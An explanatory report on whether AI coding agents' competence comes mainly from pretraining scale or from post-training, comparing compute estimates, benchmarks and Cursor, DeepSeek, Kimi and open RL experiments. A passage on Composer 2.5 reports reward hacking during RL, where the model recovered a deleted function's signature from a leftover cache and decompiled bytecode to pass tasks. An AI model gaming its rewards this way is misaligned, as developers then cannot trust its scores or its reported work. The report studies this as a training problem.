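# Does agentic competence come from pretraining scale or from post-training?

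## What are pretraining, post-training and agentic competence?

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with access to tools, that finishes multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or searching the web, observing the results and correcting its errors. Agentic competence is the ability to do this. Developers train the language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, which comes first and usually takes longest, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text and code. Post-training is everything developers do to the model's weights afterwards. Researchers disagree about which phase contributes more to agentic competence, and most companies disclose too little about model size and training for outsiders to settle the question.

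The disagreement matters for law as well as engineering. Some people want AI to remain a tool that answers questions and drafts text but does not pursue tasks on its own. They propose a compute cap, which would ban training that uses more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit of training compute). The cap would fail if a developer could stay under it and still make a capable agent through extra training that the rule does not count.

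### How developers make an agent

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes more about its training than most of its rivals, so its models are the easiest to use as an example. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the weights (37 billion of 671 billion). DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a little under two months.

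Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. It has had no explicit training in following instructions, keeping to a tool format or holding a conversation over many turns. Agent software relies on all three, and Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* that base models often produce malformed or unstable output when run in it. When the researchers instead presented each task as a half-finished work log to continue, base models could solve some real programming tasks.

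Pretraining is also not uniform. Qin and colleagues tested checkpoints of an in-house model from five successive stages of one pretraining run. Its success rate on a standard coding benchmark rose from 10.15% to 27.30% during the third stage, when the developers first mixed in data resembling agent transcripts. They also lengthened the training text from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens in that stage, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. Still, most of the increase probably came from a change in the kind of training, since the later stages added only about three points.

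Some developers give a finished base model more next-token training, often on code. This is called continued pretraining, or mid-training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model this way. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, another developer's open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters and 32 billion active, and trained it further on data that was mostly code. Continued pretraining uses the same method as pretraining but comes after it, often at a different company, so a rule that counts "pretraining" could reasonably be read as including or excluding it.

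The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which uses little data and trains the model to imitate example responses. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on V3's base model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that R1's main fine-tuning set had about 6.4 billion tokens. Even over two passes, that is less than a thousandth of the tokens used to pretrain V3.

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces imitation with trial and scoring. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the loop in detail for R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained by RL alone:

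1. Draw 32 questions, mostly from mathematics, coding and logic, and have the model write 16 answers to each.
2. Score each answer by rule. A program checks the final result or runs the code against tests, and a second reward, with the same weight, covers the format. 
3. Compare each answer with the others to the same question. The advantage of answer *i* is A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation).
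4. Change the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with no change in its size and no human-written reasoning to copy.

In RL, an agent learns from rollouts, each of which is one complete attempt at a task, including all its tool calls and their results. In Cursor's training, each rollout begins in an isolated copy of a codebase, where the model can read and edit files, run commands and search. The reward depends on whether the final code is correct, how succinct it is and how well it follows engineering practice. When a long task exceeds the model's context window, the model summarizes its work so far and continues. The final reward also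 applies to these summaries, so RL improves them too.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software that supplies the tools, runs the model's actions and returns the results. Cursor trains its model in the same harness that its customers use, so the model's skill depends to some degree on that harness.

Finally, a model uses compute each time someone runs it. Reasoning models learn in training to write out long stretches of working before they answer or act. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during RL, though DeepSeek had not rewarded length. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it trained that model to think briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones. This thinking uses compute on every task, and counts of training compute don't include it.

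### How to count the compute

The usual estimate for pretraining is a single multiplication:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting the operations per parameter for each token, as in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models. The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about 4. For DeepSeek-V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

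Chip time offers a check on compute estimates. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800 hours for pretraining. At the peak speed Epoch AI assumes (1.5 × 10^15 operations a second), those hours could have delivered about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the chips ran at roughly 23% of their peak. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, so an outsider who knew only the chip hours and assumed typical utilisation would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. This is a favourable case, and the error can be far larger for closed models. Epoch AI marks its estimates as good to within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31, and puts GPT-4 in the widest band because its inputs come from secondhand reports. A claimed twofold difference in compute between two closed models is therefore often well within the error.

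RL uses compute to generate rollouts and then to update the weights. Generation takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token (Epoch AI estimates about 4 for DeepSeek-V3, whose attention mechanism needs an unusual amount of compute), and the update adds about 4 more. The arithmetic is no harder than for pretraining, but the number of tokens is harder to determine because attempts vary in length and developers seldom publish how many were made.

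An early estimate of R1's RL compute was probably about 100 times too high. Soon after R1's release in January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the model's first RL phase used 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. DeepSeek had not yet published the batch size, so Epoch AI used one from an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, and flagged this as its largest uncertainty. Epoch AI later suggested the estimate as a baseline for OpenAI's o1, and The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated it. DeepSeek has since disclosed that it used 32 questions with 16 answers each, which comes to about 5 million answers over the whole run, while Epoch AI had assumed more than 500 million. If the answers averaged the 4,000 tokens that Epoch AI assumed, the phase used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining.

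The share is different again when measured in chip time. DeepSeek reports about 198 hours on 512 H800s for R1-Zero, roughly 4% of V3's pretraining chip hours. Longer answers than Epoch AI assumed would explain part of the gap between 0.2% and 4%. Low utilisation probably explains much of the rest, since generating text one token at a time often leaves chips idle. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5–20% utilisation for RL and 15–35% for pretraining. Regulators could disagree by an order of magnitude about the size of the same RL run, depending on whether they counted FLOP or chip hours.

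Compute counts can also miss two other parts of training. Agent rollouts need computers to act on, and these run on ordinary processors that FLOP estimates leave out. Cursor's infrastructure for Composer 2, for example, can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in each cluster. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip hours, but it distilled reasoning ability from a model in the R1 series, and DeepSeek's cost table doesn't include the training of that model. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the large model that wrote its data.

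These gaps mattered less when post-training used little compute. Epoch AI says that until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. In February 2026, Cursor said that post-training Composer 1.5 had taken more compute than pretraining its base model. A rule that counted only pretraining would miss about 1% of the compute used for most of the older models, but more than half of the compute used for Composer 1.5.

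### How researchers measure agents

Most published comparisons of coding agents use a few benchmarks, and each has faults that matter for the question of scale against post-training.

SWE-bench takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and must produce a change that passes hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. For about a year and a half it was the standard score in model announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

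One reason was bad tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned, so correct fixes failed. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, and they leave the strongest models with similar scores near the top. The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce details of some official fixes from memory, including the wording of a code comment in one case.

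Contamination can be mistaken for evidence that scale makes better agents. The memorised fixes come from public code, which models read in pretraining, so a model with a larger pretraining run may score higher partly because it has seen more of the answers.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks built in a similar way. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of those tasks are broken too.

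SWE-bench Multilingual extends the idea to other programming languages. Its tasks are small, as are those in SWE-bench Verified. The Cursor team puts the median fix in both at 7 to 10 changed lines, compared with 181 in CursorBench, its own benchmark of real requests from its engineers. Terminal-Bench, which the Laude Institute maintains, gives an agent a command line and a wider range of tasks, but Cursor objects that many of them, such as computing chess moves, are puzzles rather than engineering. CursorBench avoids some of these faults, but it is private, and Cursor has a stake in how its own models score.

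The harness can change scores as much as a new model does. Kimi K2.5's developer reports a score of 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, but the model gets 65.1% in Cursor's harness. Composer 2, which Cursor built by training Kimi K2.5 further, gets 73.7% in that same harness. The like-for-like gain from Cursor's training is therefore 8.6 points, compared with 0.7 points if the developer's score is the baseline. Cursor nevertheless describes the two models as similar on this benchmark.

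METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures models by task length. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly software work, and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time (METR also reports an 80% version). Unlike a percentage, the time horizon has no upper limit, so it suits comparisons across generations of models. But METR has few long tasks, so its estimates for the strongest models are very imprecise. The time horizon is also weak evidence of how well models do work that a program cannot easily check.

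### Three hypotheses

One view is that agentic competence depends on pretraining scale. On this view, post-training draws out what the base model already contains, so it eventually stops helping, and only a bigger pretraining run raises the limit. A cap on pretraining compute would then hold agents back. It would be evidence against this view if a model of fixed size kept improving as an agent over several rounds of RL alone.

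The opposite view is that once a base model is good enough, its competence as an agent depends mainly on post-training, through the supply of tasks, the quality of the scoring and the amount of RL. Models with the same pretraining would then differ widely in competence, and a cap on pretraining would not limit most of what determines it. If larger base models were clearly better agents after identical RL, that would count against this view.

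The last possibility is that the two multiply each other, so that a given amount of RL improves the model more when the base is better. One mechanism, which Epoch AI mentions in its analysis of R1, is that a strong base model makes rewards less sparse. Under the advantage formula above, if all 16 answers to a question are wrong, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about that question. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries gets at least one success in a group of 16 only 1.6% of the time. At one in a hundred the figure is 15%, and at one in ten it is 81%. So a modest improvement in the base model can let RL learn from problems it could not use before.

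Cursor has some direct evidence. It gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put all three versions through identical RL. The versions that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps. This shows that better pretraining helps the final agent, but the ordering would be the same if the effects of pretraining and RL only added together. Cursor's larger claim, that investment in both stages yields "compounding gains", is based on successive Composer versions that each improved on the last, which additive effects would also explain.

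An experiment needs at least four models to test whether the effects of pretraining and RL multiply or add. It should give a weaker and a stronger base model each a small and a large amount of the same RL. The effects multiply if the larger amount helps the stronger base more. The scale of measurement also matters, because a gain from 80% to 90% on a benchmark with broken tasks is not the same size as a gain from 10% to 20%. If the effects multiply, a cap on pretraining would slow the growth of agentic competence but not stop it, since every improvement in RL would raise what a developer could get from a model just under the cap.

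## How much did agents improve when the same pretrained model was trained further?

Cursor and several open research groups have published agent scores for a pretrained model before and after more training. Size and pretraining stay fixed, so the gain must come from something the developer did later. Most of the published gains are between 6 and 28 percentage points. They come partly from greater skill at the task and partly from practice with one particular set of tools.

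### Composer 1.5: 20 times as much RL

The cleanest commercial case is Composer 1.5, which Cursor released in February 2026. Cursor built it from the same pretrained model as Composer 1, its first agentic coding model, but scaled up RL 20-fold. Cursor did not name the pretrained model, so outsiders don't know its size. The table gives Cursor's own scores for all four Composer models and for Kimi K2.5, the open Moonshot AI model that Composer 2 and 2.5 started from.

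| Model | Starting weights | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | Not named | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | Same as Composer 1 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | n/a | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 63.2 (harder version) | 79.8 | 69.3 |

Composer 1.5 beat Composer 1 by 6.2 points on CursorBench, 9.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7.9 on Terminal-Bench. The 20-fold increase in RL is about 4.3 doublings, so each doubling added 1.4 to 2.1 points on average. Cursor says the gains were largest on hard tasks and concludes that RL can be scaled further with "predictable intelligence improvements".

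Total training compute grew much less than 20-fold. If pretraining took 1 unit of compute, Composer 1.5's post-training took at least 1 more, since Cursor says it used more compute than pretraining. If nearly all of that was RL, and if "20x" refers to compute, then Composer 1's RL took at least 0.05 units. Total compute therefore rose from about 1.05 units to 2, or 1.9-fold, and by more if post-training took well over 1 unit. So Cursor used the equivalent of a second pretraining run to gain 6 to 9 points. Testing the scale hypothesis would require comparing this with the gain from putting the same compute into a larger pretrained model, which is unknown.

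Composer 1.5 also differed from Composer 1 in more than the amount of RL. Cursor introduced self-summarization with Composer 1.5 and calls the model's thinking stages critical to its intelligence. If Composer 1.5 thinks for longer than Composer 1 did, some of the gain comes from inference compute, though the model learned to use that compute in RL.

### Composer 2: a new base and a new recipe

Composer 2 followed in March 2026 and scored 17.1 points above Composer 1.5 on CursorBench. This is nearly three times the previous step, but Cursor changed the pretrained model as well as the training. The recipe in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* has four stages:

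1. Cursor compared three open models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It tested their knowledge of code libraries, their ability to track a file through dozens of edits, and how well they predicted the text of Cursor's private codebase.
2. It gave Kimi K2.5 continued pretraining, mostly on code. The bulk of this used sequences of 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase extended them to 256,000. A brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks came last.
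3. It ran RL on tasks that resemble its customers' requests, with several rollouts per task and no task used twice. Later in training it favoured harder tasks, which it identified by how many turns and thinking tokens the rollouts took.
4. Alongside the main reward, it rewarded good coding style and communication, and penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also penalised length.

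The length penalty is C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)), where x is a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty rises quickly at first and then flattens, so an unnecessary step adds a larger penalty on an easy task than on a long one. Cursor also removed the division by the standard deviation of the rewards from the advantage calculation that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. When every rollout in a group is equally correct, that division turns trivial differences in style into large updates.

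Cursor ignored agent benchmarks when it chose the base model, because it had found that agentic ability can change drastically during RL. GLM-5 was the better agent before this training, scoring 42.7 on CursorBench to Kimi K2.5's 36.0, and 59.6 on Terminal-Bench to Kimi's 47.3. Cursor picked Kimi, which had the best score for coding knowledge and ran efficiently on its infrastructure. The resulting model, Composer 2, scored higher than GLM-5 on all three benchmarks. This suggests that a developer can make up a deficit in agentic ability after pretraining. It doesn't prove that Cursor chose correctly, because GLM-5 might have scored even higher with the same training. Cursor evidently thought a deficit in knowledge was harder to fix, since it tested the base models' knowledge before training.

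Composer 2, which Cursor trained further from Kimi K2.5, scored 25.3 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, 14.4 higher on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. Kimi K2.5 was already a working agent with Moonshot's post-training, so these gains measure what Cursor's training added, not the total effect of post-training on a raw base model. They also combine the effects of continued pretraining and RL. Continued pretraining probably contributed, as it did in Cursor's test on a smaller Qwen model, but Cursor has not published a version of Composer 2 trained without it.

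eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor left the new base model, Kimi, out of its launch announcement and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to it. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called the omission "a miss". Moonshot's congratulatory post, reproduced by Willison (2026), describes Composer 2 as Kimi K2.5 with continued pretraining and "high-compute RL". Anyone who relied on the launch announcement would have credited Cursor's training with the entire improvement over Composer 1.5. Similar mistakes are possible whenever a company sells successive models under one name without identifying their base models.

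### Composer 2.5: the same checkpoint again

In May 2026 Cursor went back to the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint and trained it with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had used for Composer 2. During RL the model had begun to solve most training problems, so it had little left to learn from them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to make harder problems, in which an agent deletes a feature from a codebase with many tests while keeping the rest working. The model then has to rebuild the feature and is rewarded for passing the tests that cover it.

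Cursor also added a way to correct individual mistakes. In a rollout with hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final reward, so ordinary RL does little to discourage it. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint.

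Composer 2.5 beat Composer 2 by 7.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual. On CursorBench, Cursor reports 63.2 for Composer 2.5 and 52.2 for Composer 2 on the same version, a gain of 11.0 points. Composer 2's earlier score of 61.3 isn't comparable because it came from an easier version. Composer 2.5 scores 56.1 on the still newer version that Cursor now uses.

The model cheated more as Cursor trained it on more synthetic tasks. Once, it found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out the cache's format to recover the signature of a deleted function. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party library's interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools, but a reward that a model can earn by cheating is a poor measure of how well it programs, and the problem grows as the model becomes more capable.

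### How much of the compute came from the base?

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2 went into the base model (The Indian Express, 2026). Cursor says that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL, which leaves about 15% for the base.

Cursor's own compute was 3 times the base's for Composer 2 and about 5.7 times for Composer 2.5. If both figures rest on the same estimate for the base, Kimi K2.5, Cursor's own compute grew 1.9-fold and the total including the base grew about 1.7-fold. This is close to the minimum increase between Composer 1 and 1.5, and the gains are similar too, at 6 to 11 points in one case and 6 to 9 in the other. Two upgrades are too few to establish a rate, particularly as Cursor improved its methods each time, but they give a rough idea of how much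 compute it takes to improve a fixed base.

The shares are uncertain because Robinson gave no unit. If Cursor counted chip hours, its share of the FLOP is probably smaller than 85%, since chip utilisation is lower in RL. The figures also don't separate continued pretraining from RL, so 85% can't be taken as RL's share of Composer 2.5's compute.

After raising its scores twice by training Kimi K2.5 further, Cursor still judged a bigger pretraining run worthwhile. When it announced Composer 2.5, it said it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using 10 times the total compute. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. By then the two had released Grok 4.5, which Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* calls the first model they built together.

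### How much of the gain belongs to the harness?

Cursor runs a copy of its production servers during RL, so that tools such as semantic search behave as they do for customers. Other developers' models were not trained in Cursor's harness, and paired scores in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* allow an estimate of how much this lowers their results. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 2.0 points lower in Cursor's harness than its developer reports, GLM-5 6.4 points lower and Kimi K2.5 7.9 points lower.

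Most of Composer 2's 8.6-point gain over Kimi K2.5 on that benchmark could therefore come from recovering ability that Kimi loses in unfamiliar software. The Terminal-Bench result is firmer, because Composer 2 still beats Moonshot's own reported score of 50.8 for Kimi by 10.9 points. Composer 2 gained most on CursorBench, but nobody outside Cursor can run it, so there is no second score to compare.

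The skill is also narrow by design. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that hosted Cursor's RL, explain that a model's weights have finite capacity and Cursor wants all of it devoted to software engineering in Cursor. Composer 2.5's results fit that aim. It roughly ties with GPT-5.5 on CursorBench (63.2 to 64.3 for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting) and leads it by 2 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, but trails by 13.4 points on Terminal-Bench, which covers a wider range of command-line work. OpenAI reported its own public scores from a different harness, so the gap is approximate.

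All three benchmarks test coding or command-line work, so they don't show whether Cursor's training helped or harmed the model as an agent for other work, such as office tasks or scientific research. That is a reason for people who want to limit general-purpose agents to be cautious about generalising from these results. It is less reassuring to people worried about autonomous programming, since that is the skill that improved.

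### Open experiments with the same weights

Academic and open-source teams have run similar experiments on public models, and they publish much more about what they did. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. It solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per problem. The team then proceeded as follows:

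1. They filtered 21,336 public programming tasks down to 7,249, dropping those with broken or inconsistent tests and unclear descriptions.
2. They ran the model 10 times on each task, kept the 6,548 rollouts that passed the tests, and fine-tuned the model on them once. They left out turns that had caused formatting errors. The score rose to 20.5%.
3. They ran RL with 10 rollouts per task and up to 65,000 tokens of context. A rollout earned 1 if its code passed the tests and 0 if not, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. The score rose to 35.7%.
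4. They doubled the context and the number of turns allowed. They also removed tasks that the model already solved two-thirds of the time, and tasks it had never solved. The score rose to 39.0%.

The low starting score makes the 28-point gain look larger than it is. Golubev and colleagues found that badly formatted commands were the main cause of the original model's failures, and it solved 31.0% of the problems when it had 10 attempts at each. With another team's harness, the same released model solved 25.4% in one attempt at each. Measured from 25.4%, a score of 39.0% would be a gain of about 14 points, half as large.

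The gain from the last step is also doubtful. The team tested the final model with twice the previous model's context, so some of the extra 3.3 points may come from the longer context rather than better weights. They also tested each version on two sets of newer tasks, from May and June 2025, that were not in the training set. On these, the last RL stage changed the scores from 36.5% to 35.0% and from 31.2% to 31.7%, which is within the measurement error. The earlier gains carried over much better to these tasks, as the original model had solved only about 14.5% of each set. In the same harness, the finished agent matched DeepSeek-V3-0324, an updated version of V3, which scored 39.6%. Further training had brought a 72-billion-parameter model level with a 671-billion-parameter one, at least on this kind of work.

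In *DeepSWE* (2025), the cloud company Together AI and the Agentica research team trained Qwen3-32B with RL alone, skipping supervised fine-tuning. The 4,500 training tasks excluded code projects used in SWE-bench Verified. At each training step, the model made 8 attempts at each of 64 tasks, using tools to run commands, search, edit files and submit its work. An attempt earned 1 if the code passed the chosen tests within 5 minutes and 0 otherwise. The team did not train on attempts that ran out of time, context or steps. Without that rule, the model was sometimes rewarded for a correct fix that it had stumbled on but never deliberately submitted, and training eventually collapsed.

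Over 200 steps of RL, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%. This took 64 H100 chips six days, or about 9,200 chip hours. DeepSeek used roughly 290 times as many, on similar chips, to pretrain V3. A small amount of RL can evidently help a model a lot if it has had little training as an agent, whereas Composer 1.5 needed a very large amount to gain 6 to 9 points. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, but the two cases differ in too many ways to fit on one curve.

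Together AI also got 59% from the same weights by running the agent 16 times on each problem. One model, trained on correct and incorrect patches, judged the attempts, while another wrote extra tests for them. This use of inference compute added 17 points, nearly as many as the 19 from RL.

After the team fine-tuned the model on rollouts from Anthropic's Claude models, 100 steps of RL brought no improvement. RL on two other collections of tasks also helped little, often because the model failed every attempt at a task, which left it nothing to learn from. So RL depends on having tasks of the right difficulty for the model.

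### Better recipes and smaller models

Later work suggests that the early experiments got less out of their base models than they could have. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on a single machine with eight chips. They first tested whether standard RL software could improve the model on 160 tasks that it could already sometimes solve. With two public recipes, the success rate climbed to about 70% and then became unstable. One cause was that the harness repaired the model's malformed tool calls, so the model earned rewards for bad output. After the team fixed this and several mismatches between the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the weights, the rate reached 95.8%.

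With this recipe and 3,606 existing tasks, the 4B model went from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified. FrogNano, another team's project, reached 61.5% from the same base by generating new tasks during training, but used about six times as many rollouts. Under FrogNano's own recipe, RL on existing tasks had reached only 48.0% to 53.4%. All of these runs started from the same weights, so a difference of about 10 points comes from details of the training that can't be seen from the amount of compute used.

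Liu and colleagues then cleaned the data. They had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes for 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual checks, and for 5,351 of the tasks a wrong fix still earned full reward. After they filtered the tasks and repaired some of them, the 4B model reached 65.0%. They applied the final recipe to a 9-billion-parameter model in the same family as well, and tested both on two versions of SWE-bench Pro:

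| Benchmark | 4B before | 4B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.4 | 65.0 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro, version 1 | 25.0 | 38.3 | 31.9 | 39.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro, version 2 | 37.9 | 59.7 | 48.8 | 70.2 |

Before this training, the 4B model had already outscored both finished 2025 agents, though on a slightly smaller set of problems and in a different harness. Qwen's developers had greatly improved their small models in the meantime, through pretraining data, post-training or both. So the starting weights matter even in a small model, and parameter count is a poor measure of their quality.

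The table is also close to the four-model experiment that can show whether the effects of pretraining and RL add or multiply, except that it compares further RL with none instead of with a small amount. If a stronger base made the same RL more productive, the 9B model should have gained more than the 4B. It gained less on SWE-bench Verified (9.5 points versus 17.6) and on version 1 of SWE-bench Pro (7.7 versus 13.3), and about the same on version 2 (21.4 versus 21.8). Broken tasks may limit the top scores on SWE-bench Verified, but scores near 40% on SWE-bench Pro are probably too low for that to be the whole explanation. A more likely bias is that the team developed its recipe on the 4B model and ran only the finished version on the 9B, so the recipe may suit the smaller model better. The 9B is also only a little over twice the size of the 4B, which is a small difference compared with those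 between commercial models.

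## What do successive versions of models of unchanged size show?

Cursor disclosed which of its Composer models shared a pretrained model, but most developers don't. Outsiders usually see only a series of releases under one name, each a better agent than the last, and sometimes a parameter count that stays the same. Even when the count is unchanged, the improvement could come from continued pretraining as well as post-training, because both change a model's weights without adding any.

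Four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and MiniMax) release their models' weights, so anyone can check the sizes. DeepSeek and Moonshot also disclosed how much continued pretraining they did. DeepSeek added about 12% to V3's pretraining tokens over two upgrades, and Moonshot roughly doubled the total for Kimi K2.

### Four families of open models

The table gives each version's size in billions of parameters, the next-token training that went into it, and its score on SWE-bench Multilingual.

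| Model | Total / active | Next-token training | Main change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-0324 (Mar 2025) | 671 / 37 | V3's 14.8T tokens | New post-training | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | 671 / 37 | V3's 14.8T tokens | More RL on reasoning | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (Aug 2025) | 671 / 37 | 0.84T more | Longer context, tool use | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp (Sep 2025) | 671 / 37 | 0.95T more | Cheaper attention | 57.9 |
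| DeepSeek V3.2 (Dec 2025) | 671 / 37 | None disclosed | More RL, new agent tasks | 70.2 |
| Kimi K2 (Jul 2025) | 1,000 / 32 | 15.5T tokens | First version | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | 1,000 / 32 | None disclosed | Reasoning between tool calls | 61.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Jan 2026) | 1,040 / 32 | About 15T more | Images, teams of agents | 73.0 |
| GLM-4.5 (Jul 2025) | 355 / 32 | 23T tokens | First version | n/a |
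| GLM-4.6 (Sep 2025) | 357 / 32 | Not disclosed | Longer context | 53.8 |
| GLM-4.7 (Dec 2025) | About the same | Not disclosed | Reasoning kept between turns | 66.7 |
| MiniMax M2 (Oct 2025) | 230 / 10 | 29.2T tokens | First version | 56.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 (Feb 2026) | 230 / 10 | None disclosed | More agent data and RL | 74.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (Mar 2026) | 230 / 10 | None disclosed | New office and coding tasks | 76.5 |

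The developers reported these scores themselves, except for those of K2 Thinking and M2, which come from a comparison in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Each developer chose its own harness, so comparisons within a model family are more reliable than comparisons between families.

### DeepSeek: continued pretraining that added little

V3-0324 and R1-0528 both start from V3's base model, so only their post-training differs. DeepSeek gave R1-0528, an update of R1, much more RL on reasoning problems. That kind of RL had greatly improved the model's results in mathematics, but R1-0528 scored only about a point higher than V3-0324 on SWE-bench Multilingual. RL on reasoning problems evidently does little to improve a model's ability to use tools.

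V3.1 scored 25 points higher than V3-0324, but here the starting weights also changed. DeepSeek trained the original V3 checkpoint further on long documents, using 630 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000 and then 209 billion in sequences of 128,000, which together equal 5.7% of V3's pretraining tokens. LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-V3.1* confirms that the model stayed the same size. DeepSeek credits the improvement in tool use to post-training. That is probably right, but training on long documents could also have helped, because a coding agent has to keep track of a long history of commands and results.

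DeepSeek's next upgrade, V3.2-Exp, comes close to a controlled test of this. It replaces V3.1's attention mechanism, which compares each token with every earlier one, with a version that needs less compute because it compares each token with only 2,048 selected earlier ones. DeepSeek used 2.1 billion tokens to train the small component that makes the selection, then trained the whole model on 943.7 billion more, drawn from the same kinds of long document as before. It then gave the model the same post-training as the last version of V3.1. The two models performed about equally on benchmarks and in the votes of users who compared their answers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, DeepSeek reported 57.8% for the older model and 57.9% for the newer.

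So nearly a trillion tokens of continued pretraining brought no measurable gain in agentic ability. This makes DeepSeek's explanation of V3.1's gains more believable but doesn't prove it. The model had already seen plenty of similar documents, so it may have had little more to learn from them. Switching to attention that uses less compute may also have reduced its ability, with the extra training making up the loss. Text that resembles agent transcripts might also improve agentic ability more than long documents do.

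The step from V3.2-Exp to V3.2 is better evidence for post-training. The two models have the same architecture and apparently the same base checkpoint, and the score rose by 12.3 points. DeepSeek trained V3.2 as follows:

1. It used RL to train a separate specialist in each of six areas, including agentic coding, agentic search and general agent tasks. Every specialist started from the V3.2 base model.
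2. The specialists generated training data, and DeepSeek fine-tuned a single model on all of it. This model was only slightly worse in each area than the specialist.
3. It ran thousands of further RL steps on a mixture of reasoning, agent and general tasks, which closed the remaining gap.

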